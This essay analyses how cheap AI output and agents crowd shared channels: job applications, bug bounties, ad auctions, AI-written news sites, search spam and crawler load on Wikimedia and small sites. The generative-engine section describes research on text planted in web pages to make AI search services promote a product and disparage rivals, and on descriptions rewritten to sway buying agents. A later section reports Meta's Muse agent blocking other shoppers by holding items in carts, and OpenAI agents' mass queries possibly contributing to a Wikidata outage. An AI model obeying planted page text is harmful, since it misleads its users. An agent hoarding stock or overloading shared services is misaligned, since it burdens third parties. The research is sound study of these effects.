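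Job applications form the largest of these queues. In June 2025 Sarah Kessler reported in the New York Times that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. One recruiter took down an advertisement for a remote job after it drew more than 1,200 applications within days, and she was still sorting through them three months later. AI only partly explains the rise, since one-click applications were already common and people apply for more jobs when hiring is slow. Employers responded with AI tools of their own, such as chatbots that question applicants before a recruiter sees them.

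*Making Talk Cheap* (Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, 2025) examines how AI writing tools affect good applicants, using data from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. Before these tools, tailoring a cover letter to the job took effort, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to finish the work well. Employers were willing to pay more for them. Once a model could tailor any letter, the letters no longer distinguished those applicants. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation fitted to the data and describe an extreme case, but they show how honest senders can lose out even when a person reads every message.

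Research funders and conferences have similar trouble. The US National Institutes of Health found that some scientists were submitting large numbers of grant applications, in one case more than forty in a single round, and suspected that AI tools had written some of them. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six a year from each lead scientist. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 15,671 the year before. Machine learning was growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI writing, but the reviewers, who are mostly unpaid, have more papers to review either way.

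The best-documented case in free software is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated nonsense and only about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four people each spent half an hour or more on every report. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 to 40 hours on reports for each real flaw, compared with 10 to 13 hours before.

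Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. In the message model, this reduced the value of a successful message, which should discourage people hoping for quick money more than people who care about curl. It also took the reward away from careful researchers.

By April 2026 Stenberg was writing that there was much less nonsense, but that a flood of reports was still coming in, many of them very good, and he was spending hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, said his team had received two or three reports a week two years earlier and about ten a week in 2025. In 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more people to deal with them.

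Unlike spam, these reports have real value, because an attacker might otherwise have found the same flaws. But the sender only has to find the flaw, while the maintainers, often volunteers, have to verify it, write a fix and publish it. Better AI agents eliminated most of the worthless reports but still left the maintainers with more work than before.

Some projects have stopped accepting code from outsiders. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes software for drawing diagrams, began automatically rejecting code from outside contributors, and the next month GitHub, the site that hosts most such projects, gave maintainers a setting to turn off outside contributions. This protects maintainers' time, but it also shuts out people who might have become maintainers, since many current ones started as outsiders who sent in a small fix.

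### Whether AI filtering can restore a channel

AI agents may also make these channels more useful. Finding a supplier, a customer or an expert takes time, and an agent can do much of the searching for a few cents. One iLands agent emailed the founder of DB Pro, a database tool, and offered to research its competitors for $20. The founder published the email and admitted he could not fault the targeting. The agent understood the product and named its actual rivals. According to iLands, another agent's email to the philosopher Henry Shevlin led to a paid commission. Looking for a $20 job this way would hardly have been worth a human researcher's time, so some of these exchanges would not have happened without AI.

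Agents can read messages as well as send them. AgentMail, whose software helps businesses send automated email, published a post about an employee who had an AI agent subscribe to newsletters and read them for him. He complained that sign-ups had led to two hundred emails a week and that people were avoiding services they would have liked because of the unwanted email. With an agent to do the reading, he could subscribe to as much as he wanted. This helps him, but it also shows how filtering can increase the volume of email, since the newsletters gain a subscriber and their senders have no reason to write less.

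Whether filtering helps depends on how senders respond. In one case from the message model, 5,000 agents each seek one sale a day and need to send 200 messages to get it. If a filter blocks 90% of messages at random, and only those that get through add to the crowding, each agent has to send 2,000 messages. At a fifth of a cent each, these cost $4, which is still worth spending for a $20 sale. The agents therefore send ten million messages a day instead of one million, and one million still reach the readers.

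If the filter blocks more than 98% of messages, each agent must send more than 10,000 to make a sale. That costs more than the sale earns, so the agents that care about losses give up. A filter can therefore look ineffective for a long time and then suddenly work once it passes this threshold. If sending becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold rises to 99.8%.

Senders who take any profit they can find are easier to discourage than senders with a fixed target. Under free entry, senders still send 90 million messages when faced with the 90% filter, but only nine million reach readers, down from 99 million. With a 99% filter, they stop sending. This may be roughly what happened with email spam, where filters made ordinary sending unprofitable and left the business to people with botnets.

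A good AI filter would do better than blocking at random, since it could pass on the offers its user would want. Senders would then gain more from choosing their recipients well than from writing to more people. This is the strongest reason for optimism, and it could work well for something like DB Pro's $20 offer, which the reader's agent can compare with what the reader needs. But senders adapt. A spammer in 2009 had to guess which misspelling would get past Yahoo's filter, whereas an AI agent can write fifty versions of a pitch, score them with a model much like the one filtering the inbox, and send the best.

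That trick works less well when the filter can check something other than the text. If a bug report includes a program that is supposed to make curl crash, a reviewing agent can run the program, and a false report will fail however well it is written. Job applications contain little that an agent can test this way. It can confirm that an applicant has a degree, but not that she will turn up on time and finish the work. Employers on Freelancer.com used to infer that from the effort applicants put into their letters. Employers can set a test or hold an interview instead, but this takes more time for everyone, including the good applicants.

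AI can also clear a review queue without checking the papers carefully. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It classified 21% of them as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but authors had already complained about reviews with invented citations and long, vague criticisms. Those authors had to spend time answering the reviews, which shifted part of the burden from reviewers back to them.

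## Online advertising

An auction sets the price of an online ad each time someone opens a page. Having to pay this price keeps ads, to some extent, from multiplying the way emails do, since sending an email costs almost nothing. But the price depends on what other advertisers would pay for the space. It doesn't account for the reader's attention, the privacy of people who resemble the reader, or the effect of ad money on what gets published.

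### One automated sale

Suppose a woman opens a recipe page with an empty space for an ad. While the page loads, the site requests an ad from a *supply-side platform*, a company that sells space for many sites. The platform sends a description of the space and the visitor to several *demand-side platforms*, which bid on behalf of advertisers and have about a tenth of a second to reply. The description includes the page's address, her device, her rough location and often a code that links this visit to earlier ones. One bidding program estimates that she has one chance in 10,000 of buying a pan that would bring its maker $40 in profit. Showing her the ad is therefore worth 0.4 cents to the maker, and the program bids slightly less. If no one bids more, the ad for the pan appears beside the recipe.

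Prices of this size are normal. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) from the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, put the average price at $4.42 per thousand ad views in early 2026. For the more efficient half of its advertisers, buying-side charges took about 14 cents of each dollar and the supply-side platform took 13. The site or app received the other 73 cents, but 19 of those paid for ads that failed the benchmark's quality tests, mostly because the ads could not be seen or nobody could check whether they could. For the less efficient half, that loss was 38 cents.

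AI tools are taking over more of the bidding. A survey of 2,020 marketers by DoubleVerify, an ad measurement company, found that 50% used outside AI bidding tools, up from 42% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). Still, AI tools direct only about 12% of ad spending (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers*).

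| Party | What it tries to get | Cost it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | More sales or views per dollar | Readers' attention, and money for poor pages |
| Demand-side platform | Fees on what advertisers spend | Advertisers' money wasted on bad space |
| Supply-side platform | Fees on the space it sells | Personal data sent to many bidders |
| Website | More ad income per visit | Readers' patience with ads on other sites |
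| Visitor | Free reading | Information about people like her |

Nobody in the table has to be greedy, since a pan maker who wanted only three sales a week would bid much the same way.

### Crowding

A site that adds an ad earns a little more from each visit. It also makes readers slightly more likely to ignore ads everywhere or to install an ad blocker. Suppose a man visits twenty sites a day and sees five ads on each, and each ad earns its site 0.3 cents. Together the sites earn about $110 a year from him. If one extra ad raises the chance that he installs a blocker for two years by one in 50,000, the sites together lose an average of about 0.44 cents. The site that adds the ad gains 0.3 cents and bears a twentieth of the loss, about 0.02 cents, so it goes ahead.

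Ads drive people away. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2013), in *The Cost of Annoying Ads*, paid people to sort emails and let them stop whenever they liked. Some worked beside annoying ads, some beside inoffensive ones and some beside none. The researchers varied the pay to estimate how much extra it took to keep people working beside the annoying ads. The extra pay was roughly a dollar or more per thousand views, enough to make some ads a net loss for the site that runs them.

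The damage also takes time to appear. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports a 21-month experiment that varied the number of ads heard by nearly 35 million listeners on Pandora, an online music service. People who heard more ads listened less, and the effect was about three times as large as a one-month test would have found. Pandora could use the result because it controls all the ads on its service. A website owner who tried an extra ad for a month would probably miss most of the site's eventual loss, and would never see the visits or ad views that other sites lost.

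Ad blockers hurt sites that show few ads as well as those that show many. In *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?*, Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2017) followed 2,574 websites from 2013 to 2016. By the end of that period, about a quarter of visitors were blocking ads. Each additional percentage point of visitors blocking ads reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months. The affected sites also published less, so readers who had never blocked an ad also had less to read. The data came from PageFair, which had an interest in the subject because it sold ways of showing ads to people with blockers.

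Browser makers can block whole advertising platforms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's iOS 27 blocks The Trade Desk from serving ads on Safari* that Apple's iOS 27 stopped The Trade Desk, a large demand-side platform, from delivering ads in Safari. A block like this affects every advertiser that uses the platform, including those whose ads bothered no one.

Advertisers have begun to pay attention to crowding. At the end of 2025, the ANA added measures of clutter and ad-to-content ratio to its benchmark, and warned that ads can pass technical checks and still undermine attention (ANA, 2026). Meanwhile, ads are spreading to new places. Rijo reported that Amazon's advertising customers can now buy space inside ChatGPT through a US pilot.

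### Data about other people

Every bidder that receives a visitor's description learns something about her, even if it loses the auction. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that these auctions broadcast the average American's online activity or location 747 times a day. The visitor may have clicked a button to allow this, but her data can also be used to draw conclusions about similar people who never agreed to it.

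In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that one person's data also reveals information about others, which lowers the price of everyone's privacy. Suppose two sisters have such similar habits that a platform with one sister's data can infer nine-tenths of what it wants to know about the other. Full information about each sister is worth $1 to the platform, and each values her privacy at 50 cents. If each expects the other to sell, she has only a tenth of her privacy left to protect and will accept 5 cents for it. The platform then pays 10 cents in total for information worth $2, and the sisters lose privacy worth $1. There is an overall gain, but the sisters are worse off.

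Now suppose the second sister is hiding an illness and values her privacy at $5. She refuses to sell her data. The first sister sells hers for 50 cents, and the platform still learns nine-tenths of what it wanted to know about the second, which costs the second sister $4.50. The platform has gained information worth $1.90, while the sisters have lost privacy worth $5. The platform and the first sister would not take the second sister's loss into account in any bargain between them.

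Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. In some cases, closing the market for data would leave society better off. Their argument also weakens the common inference that people who give their data away for almost nothing must not care about privacy. They may care a good deal but think the platform can already guess most of what they share.

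The theory doesn't establish how big the loss is. That depends on how much one person's data reveals about another and how much people mind. The first should increase as AI models get better at prediction. Some inferences are welcome, such as when a bank recognises a stolen card from the way thieves have used other cards.

### Pages built to carry ads

Bids also affect what people publish. A *made-for-advertising site* exists mainly to show ads. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) describes such sites as using sensational headlines to attract visitors to low-quality content, often with pop-ups and autoplay videos. Many attract visitors by buying clickbait ads on social networks and other sites, though AI-written news sites often get visitors from Google without paying for them.

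AI makes these sites much cheaper to fill. Suppose a site pays nothing to attract visitors, shows three ads per page at $2.50 per thousand views each, and keeps 70% of the revenue, or about half a cent per visit. An article that costs $50 to write needs about 9,500 visits to pay for itself, while one that an AI model writes for five cents needs ten. As in the message model, people will keep adding pages until the average page only just covers its cost.

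The 2023 study used records of individual ad views from 21 advertisers, who spent $123 million on 35.5 billion views between September 2022 and January 2023. ANA (2023) reported that made-for-advertising sites received 21% of the views and 15% of the money, so a thousand views cost about $2.50 on those sites and about $3.70 elsewhere. ANA blamed buyers for chasing low prices, and found that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could check by hand.

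These 21 advertisers were not a random sample. Sixty-seven ANA members volunteered, but legal and other obstacles kept 46 of them from obtaining the records of their own advertising. ANA's estimate that such sites took $13 billion a year worldwide assumes that the rest of an $88 billion market bought ads the same way these 21 did.

Later editions found a much smaller share.

| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Spending covered | Share going to made-for-advertising sites |
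|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 – January 2023 | 21 | $123 million | 15% |
| April – June 2025 | 21 | $146 million | 0.8% (median) |
| July – September 2025 | 21 | $142 million | 0.39% |
| January – March 2026 | 66 | $160 million | 1.1% |

The first row covers only the open web, meaning sites outside search engines and the big social networks. From 2024 the benchmark also included internet-connected television, according to HispanicAd's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study*. Television received 47.5% of the spending in early 2026. If none of the television spending went to made-for-advertising sites, their 1.1% of the total would be about 2% of non-television spending, still far below 15%.

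Small changes between quarters mean less. ANA (2026) gave a range of 0.4% to 0.6% for 2025, although ANA (2025) had reported a median of 2.3% falling to 0.8% within that year. The number of advertisers supplying data also nearly doubled in early 2026, so the rise to 1.1% may partly reflect the new advertisers' habits. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), an August summary of the newest edition, reported that 45.1% of spending reached ads that met all of ANA's standards. According to ANA, a similar measure was 36% in the complete 2023 study. The summary gave no separate share for made-for-advertising sites.

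The number of AI-written news sites has grown quickly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counts those that look like ordinary news sites but publish a substantial amount of AI-written material with little human oversight and without disclosing the AI. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) reports that NewsGuard had found 3,006 of these sites by March 2026, and that they often made their money from ads sold by automated auction. By July the count had reached 3,749, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026).

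The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found many more. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) describes his list of about 4,000 sites, most of them in French. A year later the list had about 15,000 sites in French alone, and Manach told Jordaan that most existed to earn money from ads. He makes the list by hand, so it may have grown partly because he searched more.

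Just 232 of the AI-generated news sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population, according to *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a statement from GESTE, an association of French online publishers. Six months earlier they had 15.7 million. Each visitor looked at only a third as many pages as on traditional news sites, so people read less there than the number of visitors suggests.

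Manach attributes more than three-quarters of the sites to fewer than 300 operators, mostly people working alone or very small firms. Some operations are not modest. Two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single site, and *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that buys real news sites, fills them with AI-written articles and claims 50 million page views a month. Action against a few hundred operators might therefore achieve more than action against ten thousand separate email senders, at least until others took the operators' place.

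### How far buyers correct the problem

The usual defence of online advertising is that it pays for things people value and would otherwise have to buy. ANA credits it with supporting good journalism and small publishers. Their value can be very large. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered people money to stop using free services, and in 2016 the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. This is a good reason not to ban advertising, but it doesn't show whether the fifth ad on a page pays for anything readers would miss.

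Advertisers can also point to the fall in spending on made-for-advertising sites. Once they knew where their money was going, they began to exclude such sites and buy more through *private marketplaces*, auctions that offer space from chosen sellers. ANA found that these marketplaces accounted for nearly 88% of spending in the second quarter of 2025, and that the number of sites and apps in use fell by almost half. By the third quarter, made-for-advertising sites were down to 0.39% of spending (ANA, 2025). No law required these changes; buyers made them because they could see that they were wasting their own money.

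Some buyers still can't see it, or don't look. In the quarter when the median share of spending on these sites was 0.8%, some advertisers spent as much as 28.7%. Exclusion also hurts honest small sites, since a buyer that keeps only a few hundred familiar sites will drop many good ones it has never examined.

TAG (2026), an advertising standards body working with ANA, estimated that between 1.3% and 2.4% of ad spending on the open web went to *AI slop*, which it defined as low-value, mass-produced content made mainly by AI to earn money. The lower figure came from examining individual pages, with people checking the ones that software had flagged, and the higher one from classifying whole sites. About 88% of this slop was on made-for-advertising sites.

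By the usual measures, these pages looked better than ordinary ones. Their ads were visible on screen more often (77.2% compared with 74.9%), and fake visits were rarer. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand views that passed the checks, compared with $6.15 on other pages. In 2023 bad sites attracted bidders with low prices, but by 2026 many were attracting them with good scores on these measures. Selecting for visible ads and real visitors does not exclude worthless pages that offer both. More capable bidding programs might evaluate the page itself, and NewsGuard says it already sells advertisers a list of AI-written sites to exclude before bidding.

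Even a perfect list would protect only the advertisers who used it. The others can keep a site in business, and may pay less for its ad space once the large brands have left. In 2023, NewsGuard examined 55 AI-written sites and found ads from 141 major brands, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*. Those brands were paying for the space and risked embarrassment, so they had a reason to leave.

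Advertisers have much less reason to change their practices on crowding and data. They often limit how many times one person sees the same ad, because repeats waste their money. But no advertiser gains in the same way by limiting how many ads that person sees from everyone else.

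## Search results and the open web

Pages that earn money from ads or sales commissions need readers, and most depend on search engines to send them. Search engines select pages by signs of quality, which publishers can learn to produce without improving the pages themselves. AI makes this much cheaper. It has also brought new traffic from programs that fetch pages in bulk for AI companies or shoppers, and site owners pay to serve it.

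### How a ranking signal loses its value

A search engine can't measure the quality of a kettle review directly, so it relies on signals that tend to accompany good reviews, such as links from other sites. Suppose two sites review kettles. The first spends $1,000 a month on testing them, and the search engine gives its page a score of 8. The second rewrites the manufacturers' descriptions for almost nothing and gets a 4. The top result brings in $2,000 a month and the next one $800, so the first site makes a profit of $1,000 a month.

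Publishers then discover that $100 spent on links raises a page's score by one point. The second site spends $500, reaches 9 and takes first place. The testers' income falls to $800, which doesn't cover their tests. They can win first place back by spending $200 on links, which takes them to 10 and leaves a profit of $800. But they would make more by stopping the tests, which would drop their score to 4, and spending $600 on links to bring it back to 10. Their profit would then be $1,400.

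So a publisher with a good page has to optimise to keep its ranking, and testing then starts to look like an expensive way to raise its score. If both sites give up testing, the score no longer indicates which one knows more about kettles. The search engine has to find another signal, which publishers then start learning to produce. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

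Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so publishers repeated popular words, sometimes in white text on a white background. In 1998, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a better signal. They treated a link as a kind of recommendation, and gave it more weight if it came from a page that many others linked to. This worked well while people linked to pages because they liked them. Then publishers built *link farms*, groups of sites that exist mainly to link to other sites. In *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011), David Segal of the New York Times reported that the department store J.C. Penney had ranked first on Google for searches as broad as "dresses" and "bedding". An expert he consulted found more than 2,000 pages with suspicious links to the store, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. The company denied any part in placing them.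 Google pushed the store far down its results, and in 2012 it changed its ranking system to penalise such links more widely.

Publishers of mass-produced articles exploited a different signal, the match between a page and the exact words of a search. Daniel Roth's *The Answer Factory* (Wired, 2009) described how Demand Media used software to work out which questions people typed and what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answers. The company then paid freelancers about $15 an article and published about 4,000 articles and videos a day. In February 2011, Google changed its rankings to demote low-quality sites, a change it said noticeably affected about 12% of searches. AI-written articles cost less, so the same business can now answer questions that too few people ask to justify paying a freelancer $15.

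*Search engine optimisation*, or SEO, is the trade of making pages rank higher in search results. According to Fortune (2024), it was a $76 billion business in 2023. Much of it is harmless or useful, like giving a page clear headings so that people can find it. *Search spam* consists of pages made to rank highly rather than to serve the reader. Most of the evidence about search quality comes from the large area between harmless SEO and spam.

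### Did search get worse?

The most thorough public test is *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They studied product reviews because these often contain *affiliate links*, which pay a site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. They turned product categories from two standard lists into 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, starting in August 2022 and repeating about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

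Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with about 2% of the whole collection. Some of that gap is to be expected, because anyone who searches for the best headphones will get pages that sell headphones. The 18% share in results from ChatNoir, a research search engine, is a fairer baseline. It is still well below the commercial engines' shares, perhaps because publishers optimise for Google and Bing rather than for a research tool with few users.

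On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. Bevendorff and colleagues hand-classified the 45 most common sites in the Google results. Fourteen were magazines or newspapers that also review products, seven were review farms and four were spam. Only one was a dedicated review site that really tested products. Spam made up 23% of the most common sites on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo, compared with 9% on Google.

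Magazines were also the most common type of newcomer among the leading sites, which suggests that adding a low-quality review section to a respected site is profitable. These publishers resemble the testers in the kettle example, who already had a reputation and found they could earn more by using up some of it than by testing. Some spam sites changed faster, starting as apparently honest review sites and later switching to masses of scraped Amazon listings.

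Over the year, spam sites often disappeared from Google's results after it changed its ranking system, but pages full of affiliate links gradually returned between changes. By the end, Google had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more, with the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page falling by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The vocabulary of the pages became more repetitive on all three engines.

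Many headlines reported that the study had proved Google was getting worse. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, correctly objected that the paper did not find this. One year of data cannot show whether search is worse than in 2015. The study covered a single, unusually commercial type of search, in English, and included no survey of whether people found what they wanted. Repetition is also an imperfect sign of poor writing, because longer texts repeat more words. The study does show that spam kept returning even though the engines were working to remove it, and that this used up resources on both sides.

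Google reported further progress in April 2024, saying recent changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. It did not publish the data or explain the measurement well enough for outsiders to repeat it.

### How many pages AI writes, and how many people see

404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack* asserts that large parts of the SEO industry have switched entirely to AI-generated content. Graphite, one of two SEO companies that have tried to measure how much AI text there is, found in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that the AI-generated share of articles passed 50% in November 2024 and then stayed roughly level. It ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025, and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI.

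Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI text in 74% of them. Only 2.5% were entirely AI-written, while about 72% mixed AI and human text. This is compatible with Graphite's estimate, since a page with a little AI text can still count as human in Graphite's survey. Both estimates depend on detectors that make mistakes, probably more often with newer models.

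Far fewer AI articles reach readers than are published. Graphite classified only 14% of articles in Google's results as AI-generated, and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. If half of new articles are AI-generated, an AI article is about one-sixth as likely as a human one to appear in Google's results. Some of this gap may reflect age, because many high-ranking pages are older than ChatGPT. Ahrefs found AI text in 86.5% of high-ranking pages, but it again counted pages with any amount. It found almost no relationship between the amount of AI text and a page's rank.

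So AI's share of published text overstates its share of what people read. Its share in search results is low partly because search engines have to sift through the rest. The French AI-written news sites that reached nearly 40% of the population in a month show that these filters can fail badly in particular places. The low share is also an average over all topics. Someone looking for a rare plant disease or an old camera part may see much more AI text than 14%, because few people have written about these subjects and a model can generate text about them for almost nothing.

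### Competing for an AI assistant's recommendation

Many people now ask an AI assistant which kettle to buy and never see a page of results. The assistant usually reads some web pages before answering, so sellers have begun to write for the model. Marketers call this *generative engine optimisation*. If the assistant names only one or two products, being named is worth more to a seller than a high search ranking, since the seller in third place may get nothing.

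Small changes in wording can affect what AI agents buy. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had leading AI models choose products from it. The models concentrated their purchases on a few products, which differed from model to model. When the researchers let a second AI agent rewrite a seller's product description to suit the buying models, some sellers gained a substantial share of the market without improving the product or cutting its price. Descriptions may sway human shoppers too, but people differ in what sways them. If millions of people use the same model, wording that leads one of their assistants to choose a product is likely to have the same effect on most of the others.

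In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed that sellers can go further by planting text on a web page, which could make AI search services promote one product and disparage its competitors. Each seller gained by doing this, whatever the others did. When several did it at once, the services' answers got worse for everyone, and the sellers lost much of what they had hoped to gain. The kettle example follows the same pattern, but here the manipulation is plainly dishonest and a single seller could cause harm alone.

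In February 2026, Thomas Germain reported for the BBC that he had published a joke article on his own website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. He chose a subject that no other pages covered, so the result is weak evidence about widely reviewed products such as kettles or headphones. It is more relevant to small firms and local services, where an assistant may have only one or two pages to draw on.

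A good assistant could instead reduce the problem. It can read thirty kettle reviews in full, notice that twenty-six copy the manufacturer, and give more weight to the four whose writers evidently used the kettle. If sellers believed that assistants did this reliably, testing would be profitable again. But an AI model can also write a convincing account of a test that never happened, so the assistant needs evidence besides the text, such as how often customers return the kettle. Shops hold most of that evidence, and several of the largest have been blocking outside agents.

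### The cost of serving machines

When a person reads a web page, the site pays a little to serve it and gets something in return, perhaps an ad view, a sale or a donation. An AI crawler or shopping agent imposes the same cost, often without the return. Suppose a shopping agent opens 200 product pages to find one kettle, and each page costs a shop a fiftieth of a cent to serve. The search costs the shops four cents in total, whereas a person who opened five pages would have cost them a tenth of a cent. The shops as a group can easily afford this, since one of them sells a kettle. A library or free software project also has to serve crawlers, but it has no sales to cover the cost.

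The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has published the best-known figures. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that cost the most to serve.

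The difference comes from how Wikimedia stores pages. It keeps copies of recently read articles in data centres near readers, who mostly want the same popular articles. Crawlers also request obscure ones, which Wikimedia has to fetch from a central data centre. On these figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much of the expensive traffic as a person's.

After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a ninety-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues thought the system should have handled the increase, but it had less spare capacity because bots had raised the normal level of traffic.

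A commenter from the Signpost, the volunteer newspaper that reprinted their article, argued that Wikimedia was partly to blame. It offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download, but for over a decade it had offered no public equivalent for its media files, so anyone who wanted them all had to fetch them one by one. Mueller agreed that bulk downloads might help researchers and developers, but doubted that they would stop the companies, which were also scraping material that Wikimedia already provided in bulk. A company that collects pages from millions of sites would rather use one crawler everywhere than learn each site's preferred method, even if the crawler wastes the site's money.

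Later evidence points to more bot traffic and better-disguised bots. heise online, a German technology news site, reported that large numbers of bots posed as human visitors to Wikipedia in May and June 2025, and Wikimedia had to correct its visitor statistics. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 describes the growth in bot traffic as unprecedented. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) reports that one of the plan's targets is to halve the time Wikimedia's engineers spend fighting scrapers.

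AI agents now add to the automated traffic that websites get from crawlers. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents it attributed to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that this may have contributed to a partial outage in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia has not shown that the agents caused the outage. If they did, much of the load came from one company, so this would be a weaker example of an aggregate externality than crowding by agents with thousands of separate owners. Training crawlers are also a weaker example, because many of them belong to a few very large companies.

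Smaller sites have fewer engineers to deal with crawlers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects struggling with the traffic. Drew DeVault, who founded the software-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fighting crawlers took between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week, which was probably a bigger loss to him than the bandwidth. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000. Blocking AI crawlers cut its traffic by 75% and saved about $1,500 a month.

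### How sites respond

The mildest responses to heavy crawling leave a site open. EFF, an American digital rights group, advises overloaded sites to store ready-made copies of their pages and to slow down visitors that request too many. This works less well when crawlers give false names or spread their requests over many internet addresses, so some sites make each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can see a page. The puzzle takes a reader a second or two, and a crawler that loads many pages much longer in total, but it can lock out people with old devices or unusual browsers.

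Other sites require a login or charge for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and to test a system that lets sites charge for each page a crawler takes. It calculated that in June 2025 Google's crawler had fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells tools to control crawlers, and its method misses some visitors who arrive from apps, so the true ratios are lower. Even so, letting crawlers in in exchange for readers had plainly become a much worse deal for sites.

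Large shops have been the most visible in keeping agents out. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Depop, a site for second-hand clothes, has announced that its American terms will restrict AI agents from January 2027 (Morton, 2026, *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions*).

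eBay's policy is less absolute. Its user agreement bans agents that place orders without a human reviewing them, but Muse could still browse the site until the autumn of 2026. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, recounts that one user had relied on it for weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale, with prices and notes on their condition, before it lost access. eBay said that it had no blanket ban and that it blocked unauthorised scraping, but it did not explain why Muse had been cut off. By November 12, access was inconsistent. Muse sometimes sent people to other sites that had copied eBay's listings, where prices may be out of date and a buyer has less protection.

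Agents can inconvenience other shoppers as well as burden servers. In October 2026, The Verge found that Muse could stop other people from buying an item on The RealReal, a second-hand designer goods site, by repeatedly adding it to the user's cart. If every interested shopper had such an agent, much of the stock could be held for people who were still deciding whether to buy. Apetrei says that The RealReal updated its bot controls after The Verge's report.

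Besides server load and crowded carts, shops have a financial reason to block agents. They earn money from ads and suggestions for further purchases, most of which an agent ignores. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has instead opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shopping agents. Its merchants want sales wherever they come from, whereas Amazon has its own shopping assistant and a large advertising business to protect.

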